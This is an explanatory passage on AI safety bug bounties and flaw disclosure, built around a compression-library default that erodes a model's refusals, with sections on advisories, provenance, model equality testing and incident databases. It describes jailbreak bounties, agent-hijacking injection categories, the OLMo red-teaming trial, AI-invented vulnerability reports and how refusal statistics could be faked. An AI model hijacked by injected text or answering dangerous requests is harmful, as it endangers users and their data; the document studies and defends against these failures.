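OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. The security program covers products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports new rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. One bonus is for high-quality reports. OpenAI values a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug and shows when someone can exploit it.

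The safety program accepts reports of risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) opened it to the public in March, and many of its categories concern agents. For example, a finder can report text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the program had rewarded only six findings, with a recent average payment of $250, the program's minimum. The post suggests that the most likely reason was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why.

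OpenAI and Anthropic have paid more for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across many topics. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The forum post lists a current maximum of $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer five dangerous biology questions. According to the forum post, both companies select the participants and require them to sign nondisclosure agreements.

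The post also describes Google's program, which pays up to $20,000, mainly for attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak a user's data.

| Program | Pays for | Does not pay for | Reward | Would the quantizer flaw qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Exploitable flaws in OpenAI's products | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | No |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, account abuse and some other risks | Jailbreaks | From $250 | Possibly, if an OpenAI product has the flaw |
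| OpenAI biology (closed June 2026) | One prompt that unlocks five questions | Other kinds of flaw | Up to $25,000 | No |
| Anthropic security | Flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure | Problems with a model's answers | $100, at Anthropic's discretion, if a third party makes the fix | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | Narrower jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | No |
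| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of models | Harmful answers and hallucinations | Up to $20,000 | No |

### Where the quantizer flaw falls

OpenAI's safety program gives the reporter the best chance. SecurityWeek reports that it covers design and implementation problems that could lead to material harm. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and the remedy is actionable and discrete. Restoring blocks of 32 weights is a discrete remedy. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a summary of the security program's early rules, OpenAI originally excluded model safety problems because they are not discrete bugs that someone can simply fix, but that reason does not apply to a wrong default.

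But the program covers OpenAI's own products, and an outsider cannot see which quantizer a hosted service uses. Without that information, the reporter could show only that ChatGPT answers some dangerous requests, which OpenAI would probably treat as a jailbreak.

The 50% rule for hijacked agents would cause confusion if OpenAI applied it here, because it measures how reliably one attack works, while the quantizer flaw changes how many requests work at all. The compressed copy answers 70 of the 500 dangerous requests, or 14%, which is well below the threshold, but many of those 70 might succeed nearly every time someone sends them. According to the forum post, the threshold is much too high even for attacks. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, someone who can try it 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success.

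Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty and gives a separate email address for them. It may pay $100 for a vulnerability that a third party fixes in coordination with Anthropic, but the reporter would first have to show that the quantizer flaw is a vulnerability in Anthropic's systems. Its model safety bounty pays for new techniques, and the reporter has none because the compressed copy answers ordinary requests. Google may reward other security and abuse problems, but it excludes dangerous answers.

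Bounties for machine-learning libraries, such as those on the platform huntr, look like a better match because the flaw is in a library. But if a program defines a vulnerability as the CVE Program does, the reporter must again argue that lost refusals harm security. The flaw could therefore qualify for neither a library bounty nor a company's bounty, which pays for flaws in the company's own products. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers how the company reports flaws it finds in open-source software, but does not offer outside finders a reward.

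These rules also affect which failures people look for. If the compressed model followed instructions hidden in an email, the reporter might earn thousands of dollars for demonstrating the attack on an eligible product, but would probably earn nothing for showing that the same model gives everyone worse answers.

A reporter who accepted Anthropic's confidentiality terms in the hope of a $100 reward might lose the freedom to decide when to warn people who are compressing models today, and a delayed warning could harm those users.

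### The OLMo trial

The 2024 DEF CON event described earlier was a bounty that did accept behavioral flaws. McGregor and colleagues report that its 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. They tested OLMo together with its screening model, WildGuard. The organizers wrote documentation that claimed too much, including support for all common uses of a language model, so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

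Staff from the Allen Institute for AI and UL Research Institutes judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Volunteers helped participants make their case. Judging a report was like reviewing a short scientific paper, so the panel did quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed.

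The panel sent most reports back at the first check, often because they contained only a single jailbreak. Many participants were used to security work, where one working attack is enough. To keep them interested, the judges introduced a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for a systematic failure.

Participants could produce jailbreaks in large numbers, and the $50 award quickly attracted too many. The panel stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated first by the demand for more evidence and then by this change. After several discussions with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations, won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping some reward for single examples, with a limit.

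Other problems came from the software and the subject matter. The organizers had three months to prepare and joined four separate systems. Participants could not label answers as safe or unsafe by hand, a feature McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable to add. The automatic scoring tools confused people more than they helped. Spot checks found reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Some judgments required specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described something dangerous. McGregor and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting it.

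The trial produced useful results, including several jailbreaks that OLMo's safety team had not accounted for. But the prizes averaged only $37 per submitted report. If the panel spent an hour of skilled work on the average report, judging probably cost more than the awards. McGregor and colleagues also say the trial would not have worked without face-to-face discussion, which an online bounty cannot easily offer.

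The quantizer report would have met the panel's standard of evidence because it included 500 paired requests and a control that restores the refusals. But it would have been out of scope, because the panel was judging claims about OLMo, not compression libraries.

### Reports that take longer to check than to write

At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI-assisted bug finding, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. Many said their heaviest burden was now checking reports, removing duplicates and arguing with people who had submitted mistaken ones. Poor reports used to be easy to recognize, but AI now produces polished writing even when the finding is wrong. Several mentioned burnout, and open-source maintainers tended to say that automation had saved them little work.

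A minority of respondents had seen reports improve, with clearer language and better demonstrations. The organizers treated the survey as a trial run, and people struggling with a backlog may have been more likely to attend, so the answers are better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

Invented flaws can get through several checks. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, including supposed critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. The invented flaws reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the maximum severity score.

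The cost to a maintainer depends on how many reports are real. If checking one report takes $c$ hours and a fraction $v$ of reports are valid, the time spent for each valid report is

$$\frac{c}{v}$$

If a maintainer received 55 reports and only one was real, reviewing them all at two hours each would take 110 hours. A ten-minute first check that removed 90% of the invented reports and kept the real one would cut the total to about 22 hours, with about 9 spent on first checks and 13 on full reviews of the remaining reports.

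At the forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, because AI-written reports sometimes name ones that do not. It also assesses the report's quality and claimed severity. A person then makes the decision.

Anthropic's bounty rules address the same problem by requiring a working demonstration. The company may close an AI-written report without payment if the flaw is false or purely theoretical. It pays only the first person to report a flaw. These rules are reasonable, but the company still has to read a report to apply them.

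### Faking a statistical flaw

An invented report about refusals would be harder to catch with a tool that looks for missing files. The library, version and block size could all be real and only the refusal counts false. Checking the source code would not disprove a claim that refusals fell from 480 to 430.

If the model and library are public, checking the claim may take no longer than reproducing a memory bug. A maintainer can compress the model, pick ten of the 55 requests that the compressed model reportedly stopped refusing, and send them to both versions. If the report is accurate, the compressed model should answer most of them again. If it instead refuses 96% of dangerous requests, like the original, and each request is independent, the chance that it answers at least five of the ten is about 1 in 46,000.

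Selective reporting is harder to detect. Someone could send thousands of requests and report only those on which the compressed copy happened to do worse. Many of these would fail again in the maintainer's test because they were borderline. The maintainer should therefore also try 100 new requests from the same source. A real flaw of this size would remove about 11 refusals and add one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 changes would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

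A large statistical flaw is easier to fake in a report than a code bug, but not much harder to check. A small one is harder to check, because confirming a one-point drop could take thousands of requests. A bounty program could reasonably set a minimum size for the change, or ask the reporter to pay for a larger test and refund the cost if the test confirms the result.

Duplicates are also difficult to recognize. The same faulty default might make one model answer questions about drugs and another write malware, and two people could report these as unrelated problems. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. The same rule would suit tooling flaws, since it would stop someone from collecting a reward for every model the library had damaged. However, someone has to find the underlying cause before the rule can be applied.

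### Bounties for flaws

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that companies providing general-purpose AI systems adopt flaw disclosure programs that borrow from bug bounties. Companies would accept standard reports of any kind of flaw and publish rules of engagement for researchers.

Under a broad program, the reporter would not have to describe lost refusals as an attack. Ownership might still be a problem, because the proposal is addressed to the companies that provide AI systems, while the quantizer belongs to a library's maintainers. The model's developer would have to be willing to pay for a flaw in someone else's tool because it damages copies of the model. That would be a sensible use of the money if many people run those copies, but the developer may not feel responsible for a file it did not make.

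There are good arguments against paying for behavioral findings at all. Nearly any model will give some bad answers, so people can keep finding examples for as long as someone pays. The OLMo panel had this problem within a day, with awards of only $50. Judges must also decide what counts as harmful, which invites disputes over money. And a company that pays for a prompt that causes a failure may learn little about how to prevent similar failures.

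Rewards may also draw effort away from repairs. Stig Palmquist, a panelist at the CVE Program's forum, argued for stronger incentives to fix vulnerabilities as well as to find them. Many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and a new bounty that paid only reporters would add to the maintainers' work.

These objections apply much more strongly to paying for each bad answer than to paying for each cause. A bounty could require the reporter to identify a change that restores the intended behavior, such as returning the quantizer to its old block size. This would limit the number of reports, because each one would require an experiment, and it would give the maintainer something to repair. The program could split the reward between the reporter and whoever wrote the fix.

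The drawback is that ordinary users often notice a problem without being able to trace it. A user who sees that a chatbot has become careless about medical advice may have found something serious but have no idea which software is responsible. The program could pay a small fixed reward for the first useful report of a symptom and a larger one for its cause, similar to the OLMo panel's two levels. It would need to limit the small rewards from the start.

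### Legal protection for people who test models

Longpre and colleagues want companies to offer legal safe harbors, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. McGregor and colleagues would extend this protection to independent testing even when a company has no formal reporting program.

Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbor. Researchers must avoid other people's data, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, and make no threats or demands for payment. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith. The safe harbor covers tests for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems, and the program excludes problems with a model's answers, so it is unclear whether the safe harbor would protect someone testing refusals.

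The quantizer reporter needs less protection than most, because the tests run on a downloaded model on the reporter's own computer. The risk is greater if the developer's online service is the only good reference. Five hundred dangerous requests from one account look much like an attempt at misuse, and the developer might close the account before anyone reads the explanation.

New laws have done little to help so far. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed bills from seven US states, four of which had become law. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model. Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have more reason to refuse an ambiguous request from a legitimate researcher. A developer might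 become less tolerant of refusal tests for the same reason.

Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing security testing. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorized test falls outside the definition. But Disclose.io points out that the law doesn't prevent a developer from treating such a test as misuse. Someone who needs to test a hosted model should first ask the company for written permission and say how many requests the test will involve and when it will run.

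## Fixing the flaw and warning those affected

The library's maintainers confirm the report and release version 2.5, which restores the old default of one scale for every 32 weights. Models compressed with version 2.5 should keep nearly all their refusals. But models compressed with version 2.4 stay faulty until someone remakes each file from the original weights and users download the new file.

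### How long faulty files last

Faulty model files can remain available long after the converter that produced them is fixed. In 2024, the maintainers of llama.cpp, the engine Ollama is built on, found that many GGUF files lacked a field specifying how to split text before tokenizing it. Without this field, the engine uses a default that the maintainers called wrong "in almost all cases". They fixed the converter, but existing files needed converting again. Two years later, *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined 305 model files in Ollama's official library and found that 26 still lacked the field.

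llama.cpp prints a warning when it loads such a file. On Hugging Face, a user called yumemio, in *Warning message*, saw it after downloading someone else's conversion of a large model and passed it on to the uploader. A warning like this can reach people who already have the file and will never read an advisory. The quantizer's maintainers could ask engine developers to add one, since an engine can see how many weights share each scale. However, many apps hide the engine's messages, and the warning would also appear for models that work well with blocks of 128.

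A warning is a reason to test a file but does not prove that the file is faulty. Of the 26 files without the field, 12 came from one small coding model and solved at most 6 of 15 programming tasks, while the other 14 worked. Patodiya could not establish whether the missing field caused the low scores.

What it takes to end a flaw depends on where it is:

| Location of the flaw | What ends it | What remains afterward |
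|---|---|---|
| A company's own servers | The company updates the servers | Answers that users have already received |
| Prompt template | Each user gets the corrected template | Old copies inside model files |
| Quantizer | Uploaders remake the files and users replace them | Files on private machines |
| Training code | The developer retrains the model or trains it further | Older versions, and models that learned from their output |

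Some repairs involve both the inference engine and the model files. When an engineer fixed Kimi K2's tool calling in vLLM, users were advised to download model files with templates newer than a particular revision. vLLM lists a different revision for each of two Kimi models. Someone who updated only vLLM would still have the old template.

### What the advisory should contain

An advisory about an ordinary bug can be short. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a memory error in llama.cpp and states that versions before b5721 have it. A user with an older version knows to update. For the quantizer, a user also needs to know which files are faulty and how much worse they are. A draft might read:

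| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Affected | 4-bit models compressed with version 2.4 at the default setting. Models compressed by other versions with 128 weights per scale are probably affected too. |
| Measured change | On one chat model, refusals of 500 dangerous requests fell from 480 to 430, a drop of 10 points (95% interval 7.1 to 12.9). |
| How to check a file | Run the attached script, which shows how many weights share each scale. If the answer is 128, replace the file. |
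| Repair | Install version 2.5 and compress the original weights again. Compressing the faulty file again will not restore the lost precision. |
| Until then | In version 2.4, set 32 weights per scale, or use an 8-bit copy if there is enough memory. |
| Not tested | Other models, languages other than English, long conversations, agents, and refusals of harmless requests. |

Users can also make a rough check from the file size. If each scale is 16 bits, blocks of 32 weights need $4+16/32=4.5$ bits per weight and blocks of 128 need 4.125. A model with 8 billion weights would therefore take up 4.5 gigabytes with blocks of 32 and about 4.1 gigabytes with blocks of 128.

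The entry on what the maintainers did not test matters because readers will want to apply the ten-point figure to their own models. Compression moved Kaya's models in different directions, so another model might lose more refusals, lose none or start refusing too much. Without this entry, some users might worry needlessly and others might feel reassured when they should run a test.

The full test record belongs in an attachment. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a study of 4-bit benchmarks, gives the exact revision of each of its four models, every quantization setting and the exact versions of two libraries. For three other libraries it gives only a minimum version, so someone repeating the work later might install a release that behaves differently.

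Maintainers should also date each revision of the advisory, because the first diagnosis may be wrong. The first version of Patodiya's Ollama study reported several broken files as defective conversions. Patodiya had compared them with other distributors' files, which were made with a different recipe. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the files with the recipe indicated in their metadata, and all five matched the originals. The conversions were faithful, and the recipe was the problem for at least one of the models.

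### Finding the affected copies

A hosting platform may not be able to list its compressed models, let alone those made with version 2.4. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, found no single official marker for quantization. The researchers had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit" and exclude names containing "unquantized". The quantizer's maintainers could find candidates the same way but would then have to inspect each file.

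Several kinds of record could narrow the search:

| Record | What it identifies | Does it include the quantization recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact file | No |
| Package URL | A software package and its version | No |
| Model signature | The publisher of a file, and whether anyone has changed it since | No |
| AI bill of materials | The components of a model or product | Only if the publisher adds it |
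| Statement that a product is not affected | The supplier's judgment about one product | No |

A list of hashes helps find exact copies of a file, but changing one byte of the file's description gives it a new hash. Patodiya had a related problem when comparing the weights in the rebuilt files with those in the originals. Hashing the blocks of weights in the order they appeared produced no matches, but a the check that ignored order showed that the weights were identical.

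A package URL is a standard string that names a package, its source and usually its version. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended putting these strings in software bills of materials, which list a product's components. According to the CVE Program, inconsistent names make it hard to connect a flaw in one project with the products that include that project. Package URLs would help find companies that have version 2.4 of the library installed, but not a company that downloaded a faulty model and never had the library.

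Not-affected statements have the same weakness. In the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format, a supplier can say that a product is not affected because it does not contain the faulty component. A phone app's supplier could truthfully say this about the quantization library, even if the app's model had lost refusals because someone else compressed it with version 2.4.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that a developer signs the original weights, but many users run a compressed file made by a third party, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The third party can sign the compressed file, but that signature proves only who published it. A draft standard for recording a model's history goes further by including hashes of the original weights, the compressed file and the quantization tool. The tool's hash could identify version 2.4, but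 it would not show which block size the uploader chose.

Liu and Tsai also checked what uploaders record in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained usable files. Nineteen had a model card that named the llama.cpp release. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

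Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the compressed files from four repositories that gave unusually full details. They could not reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files exactly from the model cards alone. The cards left out a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. For some models, the cards also left out which blocks of weights get more bits, which the label "Q4_K_M" does not specify. With both details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files on an ordinary PC processor and five of eight on another common type.

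An investigator could use the same method on a file of unknown origin by compressing the original model with version 2.4 and comparing the result with the file. A match would be strong evidence that version 2.4, or an equivalent recipe, produced the file, but a mismatch would prove little because the uploader may have used a different compiler.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model sign a list of everything used, including the original weights, the recipe, any sample data and the build environment. With these lists, the quantizer's maintainers could search for every file with blocks of 128, and anyone could check an uploader's claim by repeating the compression. That check would not show that the file works well, as Patodiya's faithful but broken files demonstrate. It also would not catch an attack like Egashira and colleagues', in which the quantizer works correctly but the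 original weights are malicious.

### Testing the repair

The maintainers should first repeat the reporter's test on a copy made with version 2.5. Suppose the new copy refuses 477 of the 500 requests, having lost 8 of the original's refusals and gained 5. The refusal rate has then dropped by 0.6 percentage points. The paired calculation used for the first test gives a standard error of about 0.72 points and a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.8. If the library's limit is a difference of 2 points, version 2.5 passes. With only 100 requests and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2.1 to 3.3, and the maintainers could not claim to have met the limit.

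They should also use new requests, especially if the repair is more complicated than restoring a default. For example, they might keep the smaller files and try to recover the refusals with an importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that the quantizer uses to decide which rounding errors matter most. Patodiya found that adding one raised a small coding model's score from 0 to between 76 and 113 out of 164 programming tasks at three levels of compression, but it may not do the same for refusals. If the sample text included the reporter's 500 requests, a good result on those requests would be weak evidence about any others.

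A repair can introduce new faults, such as refusals of harmless requests, so the maintainers need to test for those as well and run an ordinary quality test. Going back to blocks of 32 also makes each file about 9% larger, so a model that barely fit on someone's graphics card may no longer fit.

A hosting platform can run only a quick test of each new file. Patodiya's test has 15 programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds. It helped identify seven files in Ollama's library that were almost useless for programming, and none of 66 files sampled from those that passed was that bad. But a test this short would miss a ten-percentage-point drop in refusals. If a platform flagged any model that refused fewer than 9 of 15 dangerous requests, it would flag the faulty copy, which refuses 86% of such requests, only about once in 400 tests.

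### Checking a hosted model against its reference

People who use a model through an online service cannot inspect its files. They can compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference several times each, then measures how similar the answers are. In the version that worked best, similarity is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The test statistic is

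$$D=\bar{k}_{RR}+\bar{k}_{SS}-2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

where $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, $\bar{k}_{SS}$ is the same for two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{RS}$ compares one of each. If the two models are identical, $D$ should be close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source agree at 24% of positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 18%. Then $D = 0.24+0.24-0.36 = 0.12$. To see whether chance could explain a value that large, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference.

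With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or hidden watermarks. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published.

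Those results are too old to describe the same companies now, but the method is still useful. Its main limitation for alignment is that it detects any difference, good or bad, so a service that refused more often than the reference would also fail. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between $D$ and differences in programming accuracy. The choice of prompts also matters, since Wikipedia passages might not reveal that a service refuses less often. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to models and included two sets of harmful requests. It warns that passing does not certify that a service runs the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

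Newer methods need less text. *DiFR* (2025) detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. A second version, which uses compressed records of the model's internal numbers, needed only two tokens.

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, published tests for services that run them. Users had complained of odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of these to wrong sampling settings. It then tested further and found widespread differences between its own service and others. Its verifier first checks that a service enforces the correct settings, then runs five benchmarks. One is a set of hard mathematics problems with very long answers, which can expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

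Another benchmark covers tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends the official prompts to a service and compares the resulting tool calls with Moonshot's own. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 calls from the official service and 1,703 from Fireworks, another provider. Every call was in the correct format, so a test of format alone would have missed that the model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks, although some of that difference may have been random. None of the verifier's six checks measures refusals, so a service could pass them all with a model that had become less safe. Adding a set of dangerous requests would be a fairly small change.

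These comparisons give statistical evidence, and a dishonest provider might recognize the test and route it to a better model. A cryptographic proof for each answer would prevent this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it, without revealing the weights.

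Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
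| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally |

This is a large improvement over the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Proving every answer is still too expensive, but a provider could prove a random sample. FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, so it could not cover a long conversation (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

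FlashProve shows which weights produced an answer but doesn't check whether they are good. Anthropic tested it on a public 4-bit copy of Maverick. If a provider committed to a model that had lost its refusals when compressed with version 2.4, every proof would still be valid. Repaired weights need a new commitment, so an evaluator could test the repaired model, record its commitment, and let customers check that they are getting the same weights. A fault in the template or system prompt would leave the commitment unchanged.

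### When the repair is complete

The quantizer's maintainers cannot aim for zero dangerous answers, because the original model answered 20 of the 500 requests. Version 2.5 meets the standard described earlier, which only requires a compressed copy to match the original within a published limit.

A single limit for all refusals may hide a serious loss in one subject. Suppose 40 of the 500 requests concern biological weapons and the repaired copy refuses them all. Its true failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 7.2%, because a model that failed that often would refuse all 40 about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the maintainers would need 299 requests on the subject without a failure. For the most dangerous subjects, they should publish the number of requests along with the result.

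Repairing the library is also different from ending the harm. In the earlier illustration, people sent 3,000 dangerous requests a day to affected copies. If a fraction $f$ of these requests still goes to old files and the rest goes to files made with version 2.5, the number of extra answers per day is about

$$3000\left[0.10f+0.006(1-f)\right]$$

On the day of the release, $f$ is 1 and there are 300 extra answers. If uploaders replace the most popular files and 80% of the requests move to the new copies, about 74 extra answers remain, 60 of them from old files. The maintainers cannot force anyone to replace a file, and they cannot count the copies on private machines. They could mark the library as fixed when version 2.5 passes its tests, but keep the advisory open and report how many of the known public files still need replacing. If an uploader never responds, a hosting platform could put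 a warning on the files or remove the files.

Later releases need the same test and should always be compared with the original model. If each release only had to score within 2 points of the one before, five releases could each lose 1.5 points and still pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points.

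## Recording the harm in incident databases and official reports

Suppose a person asks a model compressed with version 2.4 of the library about mixing cleaning products, follows the answer and is hospitalized. The library's advisory describes the flaw but has no place to record the injury. Several databases collect such events, and a few laws require companies to report the worst of them. Most of these systems record harm that has already happened, and few have a field for the tool that led to it.

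### Six databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public accounts of harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Each entry covers one event, and editors attach every news article, court filing or company statement about it. Anyone can submit a source. An editor then checks that the source supports the date, system and harm, but does not investigate the event independently.

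The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, language models pick out the incidents and hazards, and another model summarizes each one from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it is still developing a way for people to submit incidents themselves. Its page gives two figures for new entries per day, about 10 and about 30.

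AIAAIC's curators add incidents and controversies by hand from public sources, according to a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no events of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how researchers used a language model to reclassify 1,600 AIID incidents.

AVID and MITRE's AI Incident Sharing are closer to security work. AVID aims to hold details that let someone reproduce a failure in a specific model or dataset. MITRE launched its scheme in 2024 to give participating organizations anonymized reports. The MITRE form has 53 fields, the most among the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed.

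| Database | One entry | How it gets in | Size | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | One harmful or nearly harmful event | Anyone submits a public source, and an editor reviews it | About 1,600 | Optional harm taxonomy |
| AIAAIC | One incident or controversy | Curators work from public sources and submissions | 1,478 | Types of harm |
| OECD monitor | News articles about one event | Language models select it | 7,027 | Incident or hazard, with types of harm |
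| AVID | One report of a flaw or failure | Anyone submits it, and AVID's editors decide | 277 reports added in the 2026 relaunch | CVSS or another scheme |
| MITRE | One incident | A reporter fills in at least 15 fields | Reports not public | Impacts and harms |
| MIT tracker | One AIID incident, reclassified | A language model classifies it, with human spot checks | 1,600 | 1 to 5 in ten categories |

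The AIAAIC and OECD totals come from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to incidents. The three databases it used define harm and incidents differently, so a larger total does not mean better coverage. Severity ratings are also incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 AIID incidents classified under the optional harm taxonomy.

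The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* fills some of that gap. Its scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The Initiative reports that the model's ratings match a consensus of experts about as often as two experts' ratings match each other, but the article on that comparison is forthcoming.

Someone looking for a faulty tool will find less help. AIID has a field for the systems involved but none for their versions, and information about causes is optional. The MIT tracker lists possible causes that its model inferred from the reports. Most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined have a field only for the model's name or leave further details to free text. AVID is the most promising of the six because, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, it explicitly includes developer tools and libraries.

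### Looking up Grok

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a useful test of incident records because xAI later blamed a specific update to code upstream of the bot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* summarizes the posts and mentions that xAI announced new content filters, but leaves out the update. One of its 34 attached reports, the New York Times' *Grok Chatbot Mirrored X Users' 'Extremist Views' in Antisemitic Posts, xAI Says* (2025), refers to a code update in its first sentence. The headlines of three other reports repeat Elon Musk's earlier explanation that users had manipulated Grok.

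The MIT classification on the same page lists the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. A researcher searching for faults in serving software would have no reason to open this entry.

OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) is further from xAI's account, and its summary connects the posts to retraining. The entry dates from July 6, but xAI said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Some of the posts in the entry therefore came before the update and must have had another cause. The summary of a second entry, OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025), does not mention the update either.

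The monitor's schedule helps explain the omission. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably end up under a separate event. A model writes the summary when the event first enters the database. xAI published its explanation on July 12. This schedule is a serious weakness for recording tooling flaws, because engineers often need weeks to find the cause.

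The language models also label similar articles differently. The first OECD entry includes two articles about Grok blaming Musk for deaths in the Texas floods. One is labelled "incident" and the other only background information. The entry even includes an article about Grok misidentifying a film clip. The OECD gives each event the most common label among its articles. This should correct some isolated labelling mistakes, but it cannot separate events that the software has wrongly combined.

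Outsiders cannot make the same check in MITRE's scheme because MITRE does not publish the reports. The MIT tracker starts from AIID's reports, so it can identify a code change only if someone has submitted a source that describes it.

Researchers who use these databases can miss an incident's cause even when the entry contains it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used only the first news article linked to each incident. For an event like Grok's, that article would usually predate the technical explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) criticizes public databases more broadly for holding mostly high-level information. It cites a chatbot whose offensive remarks were classified as "distributional bias". That label would not help an engineer decide whether to check the training data, the prompt or the serving code.

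### Entering the quantizer flaw before anyone is hurt

AIID would classify the quantizer flaw as an "issue", meaning a risk that has not yet led to a known event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this second category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after the review queue filled with useful reports that did not qualify as incidents. Submitting an issue still requires a public source. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors confined to testing from the incident collection, so the 55 lost refusals alone would not qualify as an incident.

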